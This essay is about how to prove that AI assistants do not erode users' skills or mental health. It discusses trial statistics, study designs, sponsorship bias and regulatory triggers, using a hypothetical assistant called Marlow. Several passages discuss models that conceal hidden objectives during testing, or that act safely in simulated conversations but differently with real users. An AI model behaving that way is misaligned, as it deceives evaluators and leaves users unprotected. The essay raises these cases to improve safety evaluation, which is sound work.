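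In the trial by Bastani and colleagues, pupils who practised with the AI version that gave hints did not score detectably lower in the exam than pupils who practised without AI. *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind* (2026) points out that this does not prove the two groups were equivalent, and that the exam took place only minutes after the practice.

### Proving that a loss is small

Drug companies avoid this problem with a non-inferiority trial. Before the trial starts, the company states the loss it must rule out, called the non-inferiority margin. Afterwards, it calculates a 95% confidence interval for the difference between its product and the alternative. The product passes only if the whole interval lies on the acceptable side of the margin. A product that is actually worse by exactly the margin has only a 2.5% chance of passing. A small trial usually fails because its interval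 is wide, so the company has a reason to pay for a larger trial.

The European Medicines Agency (EMA), which assesses drugs for the European Union, accepts this method for side effects as well as benefits. A draft of its *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025) lets a company show that a drug does not increase a risk unacceptably by comparing it with another drug, a placebo or no treatment. The FDA's *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials to Establish Effectiveness* (2016) explains the same statistics but makes no recommendations about using them for safety.

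A product can pass and still be worse than the alternative, because passing shows only that any loss is smaller than the limit. If the interval for Marlow runs from a loss of 0.5 points to a loss of 2.5, Marlow passes under its 3-point limit even though its users have almost certainly lost something.

The conclusion therefore depends on the margin, which researchers usually express in standard deviations. If scores on Marlow's writing test have a standard deviation of 15 points, the 3-point limit for adults is 0.2 standard deviations and the 1.5-point limit for students is 0.1. *StudentBench* (2026), a comparison of AI and human tutors, used a margin of 0.25 in each direction, in line with earlier research. That would be too wide for a safety limit. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (Li, Bray and colleagues, 2026) cites a review in which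 the typical school programme raised scores by 0.10 standard deviations. An assistant could lower scores by 0.20, twice what such a programme adds, and still be within a margin of 0.25.

A margin in standard deviations also lets a company pass more easily by using an unreliable test. If half the variance in people's scores is random error, a true loss of 0.2 standard deviations in ability appears as a loss of only 0.14 in scores. A regulator should set the margin in points on a named test or require the test to be reliable.

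### How many people a trial needs

The number of people needed in each group is:

*n* = 2(*z*₁ + *z*₂)² / *d*²

Here *d* is the margin in standard deviations. *z*₁ depends on the accepted chance of passing a product as harmful as the margin, and is 1.96 for a 2.5% chance. *z*₂ depends on the desired chance of passing a harmless product, and is 1.28 for a 90% chance. The top of the formula is then about 21, so a margin of 0.1 standard deviations requires 21 / 0.1², or about 2,100, people per group.

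| Margin, in standard deviations | Loss on Marlow's test | People per group who must finish | People per group to recruit if 20% drop out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.5 points | 2,100 | 2,625 |
| 0.2 | 3 points | 525 | 660 |
| 0.3 | 4.5 points | 235 | 295 |

Halving the margin quadruples the number of students needed. These figures also assume that the assistant does no harm. If Marlow lowers students' scores by 0.05 standard deviations, which is within the 0.1 limit, the trial has to distinguish 0.05 from 0.1 and needs 8,400 students per group. Giving students a writing test at the start and adjusting for their scores would roughly halve the number needed, if those scores have a correlation of 0.7 with final scores.

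The company also promised that at most 2 extra people in 100 would lose 15 points or more. If 5 in 100 people would lose that much anyway, because of illness or a bad day, testing this promise requires about 2,500 adults per group. This is nearly five times as many as testing the average requires, so a trial designed around the average could easily miss a minority who do badly.

Testing each type of user separately takes even more participants. To show that Marlow meets the 0.1 margin for each of four types of student, the company needs 2,100 students of each type in each group. Even then, a harmless assistant would pass all four tests only about 66% of the time (0.9⁴). Raising that to 90% takes about 3,050 of each type in each group, or more than 24,000 students in the whole trial.

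In the larger fractions trial in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, for example, the 95% interval ran from −0.36 to −0.03 standard deviations. The loss could be as large as 0.36, so the assistant fails a margin of 0.2 as well as the stricter margin of 0.1. But a critic who had to prove a loss greater than 0.1 would also fail, because the loss could be as small as 0.03.

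The formula also assumes that people are individually randomised to get the assistant or not. Li and colleagues instead randomised 55 whole classes, with 7,200 students in total. Students in classes with AI tools scored 0.32 standard deviations higher in supervised exams, with an interval from 0.06 to 0.59. That is about as precise as a trial of 240 individually randomised students. The result would still pass either margin, because the whole interval is above zero. However, it applies to tools that instructors built for their own courses, not to any chatbot a student might use.

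### When a careless trial helps the company

Careless work in a non-inferiority trial can help the company because it hides harm, whereas in a trial meant to prove a benefit it usually hurts the company by hiding the benefit. The EMA warns that a trial unable to detect differences makes two treatments look more alike than they are. Marlow may pass despite being harmful if the people given it hardly use it, or if the test is so easy that everyone gets full marks.

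To check that its study can detect harm, the company could add a positive control, which would be a third group that uses a chatbot already known to lower unassisted scores. The FDA's driving studies use an impairing drug for the same purpose.

Dropout can also hide harm. Suppose 10% of Marlow's users lose 15 points and the rest lose nothing, an average loss of 1.5 points. If half of those who lost skill find the final test discouraging and don't take it, the average loss among the remaining users is only 0.8 points. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (Trattner, 2026), a proposal for testing whether AI fact-checking tools leave people better or worse at judging claims alone, recommends estimating the effect on everyone who entered the trial, including those who never took the final test.

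### Rare and severe harm

A trial of 4,200 people cannot show that an assistant never triggers a psychotic episode. If a harm affects a proportion *p* of users, the chance that none of *n* users suffers it is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when *n* × *p* is about 3. So researchers who follow *n* users and see no cases can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about 3/*n*. To rule out a rate of 1 in 100,000, they need 300,000 users with no cases. If one case appears, they need about 470,000 users.

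Even then, many people could suffer. A rate of 1 in 100,000 among OpenAI's 1.2 billion weekly users would mean 12,000 people.

The calculation also assumes that nobody would suffer the harm without the assistant, which is false for psychosis. Suppose 30 people in 100,000 would develop it each year without the assistant. Among 300,000 users, researchers would expect 90 cases, and they could not detect 3 more caused by the assistant. To rule out an increase of 1 in 100,000, they would need roughly 63 million people in each group. No company will run a trial that large with medical interviews. For the rarest harms, companies have to rely on tests of the assistant's behaviour and on reports from users, which are weaker evidence about what happens to people.

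### Four ways to run the comparison

Slow, common losses are easier to study. The designs below differ mainly in what the researchers randomise and when they test people.

| Design | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| **Months of randomised access:** some people get the assistant and others go without | The effect of having the assistant, compared with a chosen alternative | The effect on people who would refuse to go without it |
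| **Encouragement:** everyone may use the assistant, but a random group gets a reason to use it more or less | The effect on people whose use changes | The effect on people who would use it heavily or not at all regardless |
| **Staggered rollout:** a feature reaches random groups at different times, and one group waits longest | The effect of that feature in ordinary life | The effect of the assistant as a whole |
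| **Tests after withdrawal:** everyone performs without AI immediately and again later | Whether a loss lasts, if there is a comparison group | How well people work with the assistant |

The last design is a way of measuring the outcome, so researchers should combine it with whichever other design they use. *An Experimental Study on the Impact of AI Use on Cognitive Abilities* (Chen and Yu, 2025) is a registered trial in which 300 people may use a language model for a set of tasks and 300 may not. The registration describes no later test in which both groups work alone, so the trial can show how people perform with AI but not whether AI changed their abilities. The registration also leaves blank the smallest effect the trial could detect.

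People who don't already use an assistant are getting harder to find. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) instead paid 625 American ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day, assigned at random. A browser extension blocked 36 of the most common services. Two weeks without AI reduced loneliness by 0.10 standard deviations, and the difference remained two weeks after people could use AI again. The trial did not test memory, reasoning or writing, but researchers could add such tests to the same design.

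The trial also had problems that a longer one would face. Only 80% of participants completed the main part. The rate was 86% among those asked to give up AI for two weeks, who could earn $80 for doing so, and 74% among the others, who could earn $5.71. About a fifth of the two-week group who finished had used AI when they shouldn't have. All participants had said in advance that they would give up AI for $40 a week, so the trial probably excluded people who felt unable to do without it.

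A trial in which people stop using an assistant measures only what they recover while they are away from it. If lost writing skill takes three months to return, a two-week trial will not detect the loss. Paying 2,100 people $40 a week for a year would cost about $4.4 million, which a large AI company could afford but most university researchers could not.

An encouragement design avoids asking anyone to give up the product. A company might offer a random group of customers free access to a study mode. Suppose the offer raises regular use of the mode from 40% to 60%, and the group's average score on an unassisted test rises by 0.02 standard deviations. Since the offer changed the behaviour of only one person in five, the estimated effect on those people is 0.02 / 0.2, or 0.1 standard deviations. This assumes that the offer affects scores only by changing how much people use the study mode.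 To estimate the effect on those people with the same precision as a trial in which everyone's behaviour changes, this design needs 25 times as many participants, or about 52,500 per group for a margin of 0.1.

Trials that randomise access to an assistant have a milder form of this problem, because participants still choose whether and how to use it. In *Designing Against Deskilling*, Maier, Schwabe and colleagues (2026) gave 137 people an assistant for fraction problems, and only 69% used it. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) ranks trials that randomise the interface as the strongest evidence available, but notes that they do not randomise what people do with it. Such a trial can support a claim about a product's default setting, but it can't prove that copying answers caused a loss of skill.

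Companies are best placed to run a staggered rollout. If Marlow has 10 million users, its maker could withhold a new feature from a random 1% of them for a year. If 5% of those 100,000 people agreed to take a writing test, the company would have 5,000 results, more than enough for a margin of 0.1. It would still have to check that the people who agreed were similar in the groups with and without the feature.

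Studies that compare early and late adopters of AI are more reliable when the order of adoption is random. Trattner describes a working paper by Strömberg and colleagues that followed 26,811 Chinese secondary students for 30 months. After students adopted AI, their homework scores rose and their closed-book exam scores fell. But, as with Facebook's spread across colleges, the order was not random, so the researchers had to assume that early and late adopters would otherwise have progressed alike. Li and colleagues made this assumption more plausible by randomly choosing which classes started one term later. Once those classes start, however, there is no comparison group left for measuring the effect of longer use.

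### What to test once the assistant is gone

Trattner recommends waiting before the main test, for example 7 to 14 days, and using new questions, so that people cannot rely on remembering earlier answers. He adds that a one-week test cannot show whether effects last for months. Marlow's maker promised a test three months after people stop using it, which would show whether they recover.

A comparison group is essential here too. In Contractor and Reyes's experiment, students with and without AI access both scored lower a week later, because people forget. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) reports that people who used AI to judge news items became steadily less accurate on unaided items over four weeks. This is worrying, but no group went without AI for the whole period, so boredom or fatigue might explain some of the decline.

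A study's result also depends on what the AI tool is compared with. Trattner gives an invented example in which people judge 70% of claims correctly after practising with AI, 70% after practising by themselves and 60% after no practice. The tool looks useful compared with no practice, but no better than practising alone.

### Carrying the results to a new version

A newer version will probably have replaced Marlow 5.2 by the time a year-long trial ends. Trattner advises researchers to archive the model version, the prompts and the answers where they can. Marlow's maker could then send thousands of the old requests to the new version and count how often it writes a whole paragraph where the old one gave a hint. A large change would be a reason to run a new trial, and a small one would be reassuring, though people may ask the new version different questions because its answers differ.

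Counting complete answers is useful only if the count predicts what happens to people's skills. Maier and colleagues found that people who requested complete answers for 10 percentage points more of the practice problems had 32% lower odds of getting a test question right. But the researchers did not test people's fraction skills beforehand. Weaker solvers may have asked for more answers, so the answers may not have caused the lower scores. One group in the same trial earned fewer points for correct answers when they asked for more help. They used the assistant less, but their test scores did not improve. A company could likewise reduce the use of a feature without protecting anyone's skills.

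The safest way to connect two versions is to randomise people between them. The company could keep Marlow 5.2 running for a small group while everyone else moves to 5.3, and test both groups after a few months. It then has to combine both the losses and the uncertainty from the two trials. Suppose users of 5.2 score 1 point lower than search engine users in the first trial, give or take 1.2, and users of 5.3 score another 0.5 points lower in the second, give or take 1.2. Each result is within the 3-point limit, but the combined loss is 1.5 points, give or take 1.7. The true loss could therefore be 3.2 points, so version 5.3 fails.

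This sum also assumes that the first result still holds. The EMA calls a similar requirement for drugs the "constancy assumption". If Marlow's new customers are younger than the people in the first trial, or use the assistant for longer, the company can't rely on the old figure.

### Testing the assistant without any users

Some promises about Marlow concern its behavior, such as standing by a correct answer or responding safely to someone in a crisis. The company can test these with simulated conversations, which are easy to repeat and put nobody at risk.

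Peart and colleagues ran more than 7,400 conversations with AI models, all using the same script of everyday requests, such as what to cook with pasta and an egg. The models responded more weakly to signs of distress that were spread out than to signs that were not, even when the researchers used exactly the same wording in both versions.

Their results depend heavily on what counts as a good reply. When the signs were spread out, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at least suggested seeking support in 71% of conversations, but it met the support workers' standard in only 3%. That standard was not arbitrary, since two of the support workers set it independently and agreed in 15 of 18 cases. But a company could truthfully advertise the 71%, so the company and its critics should agree on a standard before anyone runs the test.

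One limit of a scripted test is that the simulated user can't react to the assistant. If it asks how she is sleeping, she replies with another question about dinner. Peart and colleagues also tested the models through a developer API, without the extra instructions and filters that companies add to their apps. A 21-message conversation is short compared with the months-long exchanges described in some lawsuits.

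*Stress Testing Chatbots to Make Them Safe* (Frances, 2026) describes a plan by Monperrus, a professor of software technology, and Stenqvist, a software engineer, to test chatbots by simulating psychiatric patients over 20, 50 or 100 exchanges. They told Frances, a psychiatrist, that a chatbot may respond well to the first mention of suicide but give in as the user keeps pushing. They planned to check whether clinicians agree with their scoring and whether a chatbot could learn to game it, but had not yet done so. Because they also hope to sell the tests to AI companies, there is good reason for someone else to run these checks.

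Researchers could test for slow cognitive harm in a similar way. A simulated student could ask for help with an essay every week, growing more impatient each time, while researchers record when Marlow gives in and writes the essay. The company could run 300,000 such conversations. If Marlow never gave in, the company could claim a failure rate below 1 in 100,000 for similar conversations, but it still wouldn't know whether real students learned to write.

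### Can tests of behaviour prove anything about safety?

In *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue that governments expect too much from tests like these. Some laws and guidelines call for evidence that an advanced model has no hidden objectives. A model that conceals an objective during testing gives the same answers as a model that has none, so its answers can't be used to distinguish the two. Seth and Sankarapu want developers to add evidence from inside the model, such as measurements of its internal activity, though they accept that these methods are still immature.

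Seth and Sankarapu's argument is persuasive for hidden objectives but mostly does not apply to cognitive safety. "Adults lose no more than 3 points" is a claim about adults, so researchers can check it by giving people the real product for a year and then testing their writing. The result holds regardless of what happens inside the model. Drug trials work the same way, and doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked. Seth and Sankarapu themselves accept tests of behaviour for narrower, less dangerous properties, such as bias.

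The argument does apply to simulated conversations if a model can recognise them. An assistant that refused to write essays for simulated students but wrote them for real ones would pass the test without protecting its users. The company can check for this by comparing the simulations with a sample of real conversations, if users agree. A trial with ordinary customers is less vulnerable to this problem because their requests need not reveal that they are in a trial.

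A company may also claim more than its trial measured. Seth and Sankarapu call a safety claim "fragile" when outsiders cannot reproduce the check behind it or when it is broader than the evidence supports. A claim about children would be fragile if it rested on a trial of adults, and so would a claim that rested on even a good trial if the company refused to share the data. User trials alone could not prove that Marlow has no tendency to make people depend on it. Its maker would do better to claim that people who try to stop using Marlow can do so, because the company can test that.

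### Testing a design measure

A safety case also needs evidence that each protective feature works. The study by Maier and colleagues is a good example because they registered their predictions before collecting data. In August 2026, they had 704 British adults practise ten fraction problems and then solve six alone. The assistant gave guidance by default and a complete answer to anyone who explicitly asked for one.

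After each practice problem, some participants saw a short message describing how much of the work they had handed to the assistant, what this meant for their practice and what to notice about their own understanding. The message did not tell them to ask for less help. These participants had about half the odds of requesting a complete answer (odds ratio 0.47, 95% interval 0.22 to 1.00). They also solved about 66% of the final problems, compared with 60% for those who used the assistant without the messages (odds ratio for a correct answer 1.51, interval 0.98 to 2.33).

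The messages seem to have interrupted a habit of requesting complete answers. After requesting one, people who saw the messages requested another on the next problem 56% of the time, compared with 70% for people who did not.

This evidence is encouraging but not strong. Maier and colleagues used one-sided tests with a 5% error rate because they had predicted the direction of both effects. The results passed with *p*-values of 0.026 and 0.030, but both would narrowly fail the 2.5% standard the EMA uses. The test also came immediately after practice, so nobody knows whether people would still read the messages after a month.

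The trial does not show that the assistant is safe, either. People who had it without any messages or special rewards solved 62% of the final problems, compared with 65% for people who practised without AI, a difference that was not statistically significant. A rough calculation from the published averages puts the effect between a loss of 0.3 standard deviations and a gain of 0.1, so the result does not meet either of Marlow's margins. Maier and colleagues reasonably conclude only that they found no evidence of harm from access.

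### What usage logs and incident reports add

Usage logs can show whether trial participants resemble the product's users, for example in weekly hours of use. Logs can also correct people's reports of their own use. Two weeks after the trial by Zhao and colleagues, participants who had given up AI for 14 days reported much less use than the comparison group. But among the 326 people who shared their ChatGPT records, the groups' use did not differ significantly.

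Logs rarely show what people can do without help. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* could provide some evidence about students' knowledge because it used a learning platform, where students solve problems that have right answers. But Marlow's logs would contain only drafts written with Marlow's help.

A company's usage data can help identify people in danger. Peart and colleagues cite OpenAI's estimate that about 0.07% of ChatGPT users show possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week. If that share still holds among 1.2 billion users, it comes to 840,000 people. The figure does not show that ChatGPT made any of them ill, since many people with these conditions would use it anyway. But the company can use it to estimate how many people its safeguards have to work for, and a sudden rise after an update would be a reason to investigate.

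Incident reports can reveal a harm that nobody thought to test for. They are a poor guide to how common it is, because most people never report anything and a news story can produce hundreds of reports in a week. They work best for sudden, recognisable failures and will miss most lost skills, which users seldom notice. If a user reports that an assistant encouraged her to stop taking her medication, the company can turn her conversation into a script, run it ten thousand times with small changes and measure how often the assistant repeats the advice.

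## Who should check the evidence, and what happens until it exists?

Marlow's maker could run all of these studies well and still fail to convince a sceptic, because it would have designed the trials, paid for them and decided which results to emphasise. But the best research needs the company's cooperation, because only the company can withhold a feature from a random group of its own customers. The law could make the company pay for the research and open its systems to outsiders, who would run the main trials. A third party would then judge the results.

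### What happens when companies study their own products

The best evidence on sponsorship comes from medicine. Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* combined 75 papers that compared company-funded studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. The company-funded studies were 27% more likely to find that the product worked and 34% more likely to reach a favourable conclusion. If half of the other studies found that a product worked, about 64% of company-funded studies would. The conclusions of company-funded studies also agreed with their results less often.

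Poor methods do not explain the gap. On the standard checklist for bias, the company-funded studies looked as sound as the others, and they were better at hiding from people which treatment they had received. But a company can choose a weak comparison or quietly drop a disappointing trial, and a checklist may miss both. In the University of Sydney's *Pharma funding biases results of drug trials* (2017), Lisa Bero, the review's senior author, argues that tools for assessing bias should consider who funded a study. Part of the gap may arise without manipulation, since companies probably prefer to pay for trials of products they expect to work.

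Cognitive safety is mainly about harm, but only four of the medical papers compared findings about harm. Their combined result is consistent with company-funded studies being either much more or much less likely to favour the product.

Social media researchers often have company ties that readers aren't told about. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues, 2026) examined 295 articles from *Science*, *Nature* and other leading journals. In 49% of them, at least one author had recently worked for, worked with or taken money from Meta, Google, Microsoft or X. Fewer than half of those articles disclosed these ties. Editors with similar ties handled about a third of the articles that had academic editors, and none of the published articles mentioned the editors' ties.

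A tie does not prove bias, and this definition counts writing a paper with a company's employee as a tie. The choice of topics is more suggestive of bias. Researchers with ties were unusually common in work on why people share false news and unusually rare in work on how the platforms behave. Companies may have steered researchers towards studying users' mistakes, or sought out researchers who already did. In research on mental health, ties were about as common as in the field as a whole.

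Bak-Coleman and colleagues also found that researchers who wrote six or more of these articles almost always had a tie. A regulator that waits ten years to look for independent experts on AI assistants may find very few.

### What AI companies publish now

AI companies publish much more about how their models behave than about how those models affect users. They usually release a model with a system card, a document that reports the model's test results. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports that the model responded appropriately throughout 69% of simulated conversations about suicide and self-harm. The figure rose to 90% with the instructions that Anthropic adds in its own app. The card also scores how well the model supports users' independent decisions, but AI models both conduct and judge the test conversations. Anthropic ran most of the card's tests itself.

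In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reported similar results on mental health. Outside evaluators also tested that model before its release, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026). OpenAI uses language models to grade its chatbot's replies for signs that they encourage emotional dependence, and in August 2026 it added tests of how its models treat teenagers.

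Such tests can't show whether anyone writes worse after a year, because no users take part. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that observing no failures in its alignment tests does not establish that the model is reliable, and the same caution applies to these tests.

Anthropic came closer with a study of real conversations. It had a model classify about 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025 to find ones that might distort a user's beliefs, values or actions. Roughly 1 in 1,300 conversations carried a severe risk of distorted beliefs, and mild risks of each type appeared in 1 in 50 to 1 in 70. Users rated the riskier conversations more favorably than average. Those who seemed to have acted against their own values gave below-average ratings, but those who had apparently adopted false beliefs and acted on them still rated their conversations favorably.

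Anthropic's study found that riskier conversations became more common between late 2024 and late 2025 among those that users chose to rate, but Anthropic cannot say why. The company deserves credit for publishing unfavorable results about its own product. However, the study measured risky conversations and could not confirm that they harmed users, and nobody can repeat it without Anthropic's data.

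In one of OpenAI's trials, described in *New tools for understanding AI and learning outcomes* (2026), more than 300 college students prepared for exams with either ChatGPT's study mode or ordinary websites. Those offered study mode scored about 15% higher in microeconomics, but there was no clear difference in neuroscience. OpenAI acknowledges that most research methods miss AI's long-term effects on how people think. It is developing a set of measures called the Learning Outcomes Measurement Suite, which researchers at the University of Tartu and Stanford are helping to test on nearly 20,000 Estonian students over several months.

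Durham University's *OpenAI says AI is good for learning* expresses scepticism about a company that invents a new measure to show that its product works. OpenAI's suite includes established tests of memory and critical thinking that the company did not design, but it also includes AI graders that score students' conversations, so OpenAI could emphasise whichever measure improved. Naming the main outcome in advance would answer most of this criticism.

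A second trial was careful but did not address the safety question. OpenAI's *Better answers, broader thinking* (2026) reports that access to ChatGPT raised the marks of first-year students at Bocconi University in Italy by almost one point on a five-point scale. The students had ChatGPT while they did the work, and OpenAI reports no later test without it. The wider range of their ideas came from a separate exercise in causal reasoning, which did not involve AI. Mariani, Pandey and colleagues (2026), who wrote the full paper, disclose that one of them was a paid contractor for OpenAI. *Causal Reasoning and AI-Assisted Decision Making*, a registration that appears to describe the same trial, lists four OpenAI investigators and a duration of three days.

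### Dividing the work

Independent researchers need money that does not depend on pleasing a company. An annual levy of 10 cents per weekly user would raise $120 million from OpenAI alone, enough to pay 27 groups of 2,100 people to go without AI for a year, at about $4.4 million a group. A research council would distribute the money. Companies could comment on a trial's design but could not veto a question or delay publication.

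The people who gather evidence and the people who judge it need different kinds of access to the company's data.

| Who | Job | Access needed | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Developer** | Assigns features at random and pays for the research | Already has everything | Can choose easy questions or stop a study that is going badly |
| **Levy-funded researchers** | Design, run and publish the main trials | Randomly chosen users to invite, their hours of use and the types of request they make | May soften their findings to keep the company's cooperation |
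| **Accredited reviewer** | Checks the safety case | Anonymised results for every participant, and a list of all trials, including abandoned ones | Wants repeat business if the company chooses and pays it |
| **Regulator** | Sets the limits and makes the decision | The reviewer's report and the power to demand more data | Has few experts and faces political pressure |
| **Court-appointed auditor** | Checks that a company obeys a judgment or settlement | Internal messages, raw usage records and current product settings | Arrives only after a lawsuit and covers only its terms |

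Most of this work does not require anyone to read private conversations. Anthropic's researchers used a tool that grouped conversations by pattern without showing them any individual's conversations. Outside researchers could run their analysis on the company's computers and receive only totals. A reviewer would have to check some of those totals against the raw records, since the company could otherwise supply numbers that favor it.

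NTIA's *Proof of Claims and Trustworthiness* (2024), a report by an American government agency, argues that companies should be responsible for proving that their AI systems work as claimed. It suggests that independent certification could help, though it considers compulsory certification of all AI systems impractical. Voluntary certification would miss companies that expect to fail, because they will not apply. A reviewer hired by the company could also lose a customer by rejecting its safety case. The regulator can avoid this by assigning reviewers and paying them from the levy.

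Sharing the work this way would not produce answers quickly. SCALE Initiative's *OpenAI launches Learning Lab to build evidence base for AI in education* quotes OpenAI as saying that some of its questions "may take years to answer well", so legislators need rules for the meantime.

### Arrangements for the meantime

AI companies could release features gradually, much as drug companies test a medicine on a few people before many. An international group of researchers, officials and AI developers that met in Singapore in May 2026 recommended this approach for studying effects on mental health. Suppose Marlow's maker gives a new feature to a random 1% of its 10 million users for six months. If the feature seriously harms 2 users in 100, it harms 2,000 people during the trial, compared with 200,000 after a full release. The users without the feature also serve as a comparison group, which social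 media companies gave up.

Gradual release works badly for harm that takes longer to appear than the trial lasts. A trial of scattered individuals also can't show what happens when a whole class uses the feature. Unless the law sets the length of each stage, a company under pressure from competitors will shorten it. OpenAI says its deployments in national education systems, including those of Estonia, Greece and Jordan, begin as research partnerships. This is a voluntary form of gradual release, in which the company and its partners decide when they have learned enough.

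Legislators could instead impose stricter duties where the likely harm is greatest, as California has begun to do for children who use companion chatbots. At the Brookings event *AI Companion Bots as a Public Health Issue* (2026), Bernstein argued that children develop through friction, such as disagreement and embarrassment, which an agreeable bot spares them. There is also some evidence of harm to users in general. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI and found that sustained companionship predicted lower well-being about a year later. However, only 37% answered the second survey, and people whose lives are getting worse may turn to a chatbot for company.

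The case for protecting children first is strong even if the evidence is weak, because children have more to lose and are less able to judge the risk. But a rule for companion features would miss a boy who asks an ordinary assistant to write essays, and neither that rule nor one for children would help the grant writer.

A third option is to let the company sell a feature for two years, with permission ending automatically unless it has delivered a finished study by then. Missing the deadline would cost the company sales, whereas without one it can postpone the study at no cost. The regulator also wouldn't have to prove harm before acting. But by the deadline millions of people may rely on the feature, and the regulator will be tempted to grant an extension. The FDA left e-cigarettes on sale for years while their makers prepared applications. The threat to end permission would be more believable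 if it applied to new customers first and existing ones later.

Courts could also reward companies that do the research. If a regulator had accepted a company's safety case, a court would presume that the product was not defective in the respects the case covered, and an injured user would have to rebut that presumption. This presumption would be roughly the opposite of the European ones that help injured users. It would give companies a reason to investigate, including those whose lawyers now advise against it.

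A court could protect a company whose product is safe only on paper. The presumption should therefore cover only the versions, users and harms that the company tested, and it should no longer apply if the company hid a trial or later evidence contradicts its case for safety. A user should also be able to rebut the presumption with evidence about herself, because her loss may be large even if the average loss is small.

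Finally, the law could let a product stay on sale until evidence of harm reaches a stated level, and then shift the burden of persuasion to the company. Companies would not have to answer every fear, and they would know in advance what would oblige them to act. However, somebody else would have to produce the first evidence, which is the main reason for a levy. Companies would also gain by obstructing outside researchers, so the law could treat a refusal of access as if the evidence had reached the stated level.

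### One trigger from start to finish

Suppose Marlow writes a full draft whenever an adult asks for one. The law allows an average loss of up to 3 points out of 100 on unassisted writing. It counts only randomised trials that lasted at least three months, received no direct funding from AI companies and tested people at least a week after they stopped using the assistant. The trigger is met if two such trials of Marlow, taken together, show a loss of at least 1.5 points with a 95% confidence interval that excludes zero. The 1.5-point threshold is half the legal limit because meeting the trigger only obliges the company to produce better evidence.

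The first trial has 450 adults in each group and finds a loss of 2 points, give or take 2.0. The second has about 310 in each group and finds a loss of 3 points, give or take 2.4. Combining them, with more weight on the more precise trial, gives a loss of 2.4 points, with an interval from 0.9 to 3.9. This meets the trigger, but the interval includes losses above and below the 3-point limit, so neither a critic nor the company can prove its case. Marlow's maker benefited from that uncertainty until the trigger was met, but now it loses if the uncertainty remains.

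A panel of five scientists declares that the trigger has been met, within 60 days of the second trial's publication and after hearing from the company. The regulator appoints the panel, and no member may have taken money from an AI company in the previous five years. The best-known researchers may all have such ties, so some members will probably have to be statisticians or education researchers from outside the field. The company can appeal, but its duties continue during the appeal.

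Within 30 days, Marlow must stop writing full drafts by default and offer to comment on the user's own attempt. Adults who have seen the results can turn full drafts back on. The company has 20 months to report on a new trial: three months to plan it and recruit people, twelve for them to use Marlow, three to wait before testing whether they recover, and two to analyze the results. Levy-funded researchers run the trial at the company's expense.

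The company must show that Marlow stays within both limits in its safety case, the 3-point limit on the average loss and the limit on large individual losses. A trial with about 2,500 adults in each group should be enough to show this if Marlow does little harm. Suppose the trial finds an average loss of 1.1 points, with an interval from 0.3 to 1.9. Adding the two earlier trials raises the estimate to 1.4 points, with an interval from 0.7 to 2.1, so Marlow stays within the first limit even when the panel counts all the evidence. If it also stays within the second, the company can restore the old default.

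| Result after 20 months | What happens to full drafts |
|---|---|
| The company meets both requirements | They can be the default again |
| The evidence is inconclusive | Adults who already turned them on keep them, but nobody else can |
| The loss is clearly too large | The company withdraws them from everyone after 90 days' notice, until a new design passes |
| The company does not report | The company withdraws them, as if the loss were too large |

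A company's failure to report results has to be treated as severely as the worst result, because otherwise a company that expected bad news would do better to abandon the trial. Users need notice because some will have come to depend on the feature. At the Brookings event, the health law scholar Sara Gerke attributed users' anger at new restrictions on chatbots to addiction. Some of them may just miss a useful tool, but they would need time to adjust too.

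The trigger will sometimes flag a harmless product. If the panel examined ten harmless products a year, chance alone would produce a statistically significant loss in at least one in about 22% of years (1 − 0.975¹⁰). This is a good reason to make the first step a change of default, which the company can easily reverse.

No study of working adults published so far would meet this trigger. The school mathematics trial by Bastani and colleagues comes closer, but its exam followed too soon after the practice.

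### Small companies, downloaded models and willing adults

Large companies can afford this more easily than small ones. The $4.4 million for trial participants comes to less than half a cent for each of OpenAI's 1.2 billion weekly users, and $44 per user for a company with 100,000 users. NTIA reports several warnings that compulsory licensing would protect established companies from new competitors. It also quotes OpenAI as supporting licences for the most capable future models. That support is consistent with the warnings, though OpenAI may have believed that the risk justified licences.

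Legislators could exempt companies with fewer than a million users from running trials and use the levy to fund any trials that seem urgent. Small companies could also rely on a larger company's evidence, but only if they used the same model with the same settings. An exemption would still leave some people using untested products, and a small companion app could do serious harm before it reached a million users.

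Models that people can download and run themselves are harder to regulate. By common estimates, the best ones are 3 to 12 months behind the leading closed models, and users can remove their safeguards. If Marlow asks students to write their own draft before it helps, they may switch to an assistant that doesn't. The law could place the duties on whoever offers an assistant to the public, even if someone else built the model, and app stores could check for compliance.

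This would not stop someone from running a model at home, but that matters less for cognitive safety than for weapons. Someone who uses a downloaded model to build a weapon can harm thousands of people, while someone who uses it to avoid writing mostly harms himself. A rule that changed what most people use would still prevent most of the harm. Trials should count how many people switch products, because a strict rule that sent half of all students to worse ones could leave students worse off.

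Delaying a product also deprives people of any benefit it would bring. For example, *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) reports a randomised trial suggesting that a well-being app called Flourish increased positive feelings. The earlier formula can show when gradual release is worthwhile. Suppose a new feature is worth $20 a year to each user if it is safe and costs each user $30 a year if it is harmful, and that without a trial the harm would go undetected for five years. A six-month delay then costs $10 per user if the feature is safe, while immediate release costs $150 per user if it is harmful. The delay is justified if the chance of harm is above 10 / (10 + 150), or about 6%.

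The objection about adults' choices is strongest against the last step of the trigger, when the company withdraws full drafts from people who have read the results and still want the drafts. Adults are allowed to smoke, which is far worse for them. Anthropic found that users in its riskier conversations were rarely manipulated and usually asked for the help they got. A legislature could reasonably let informed adults keep the feature and require only the warning and the change of default.

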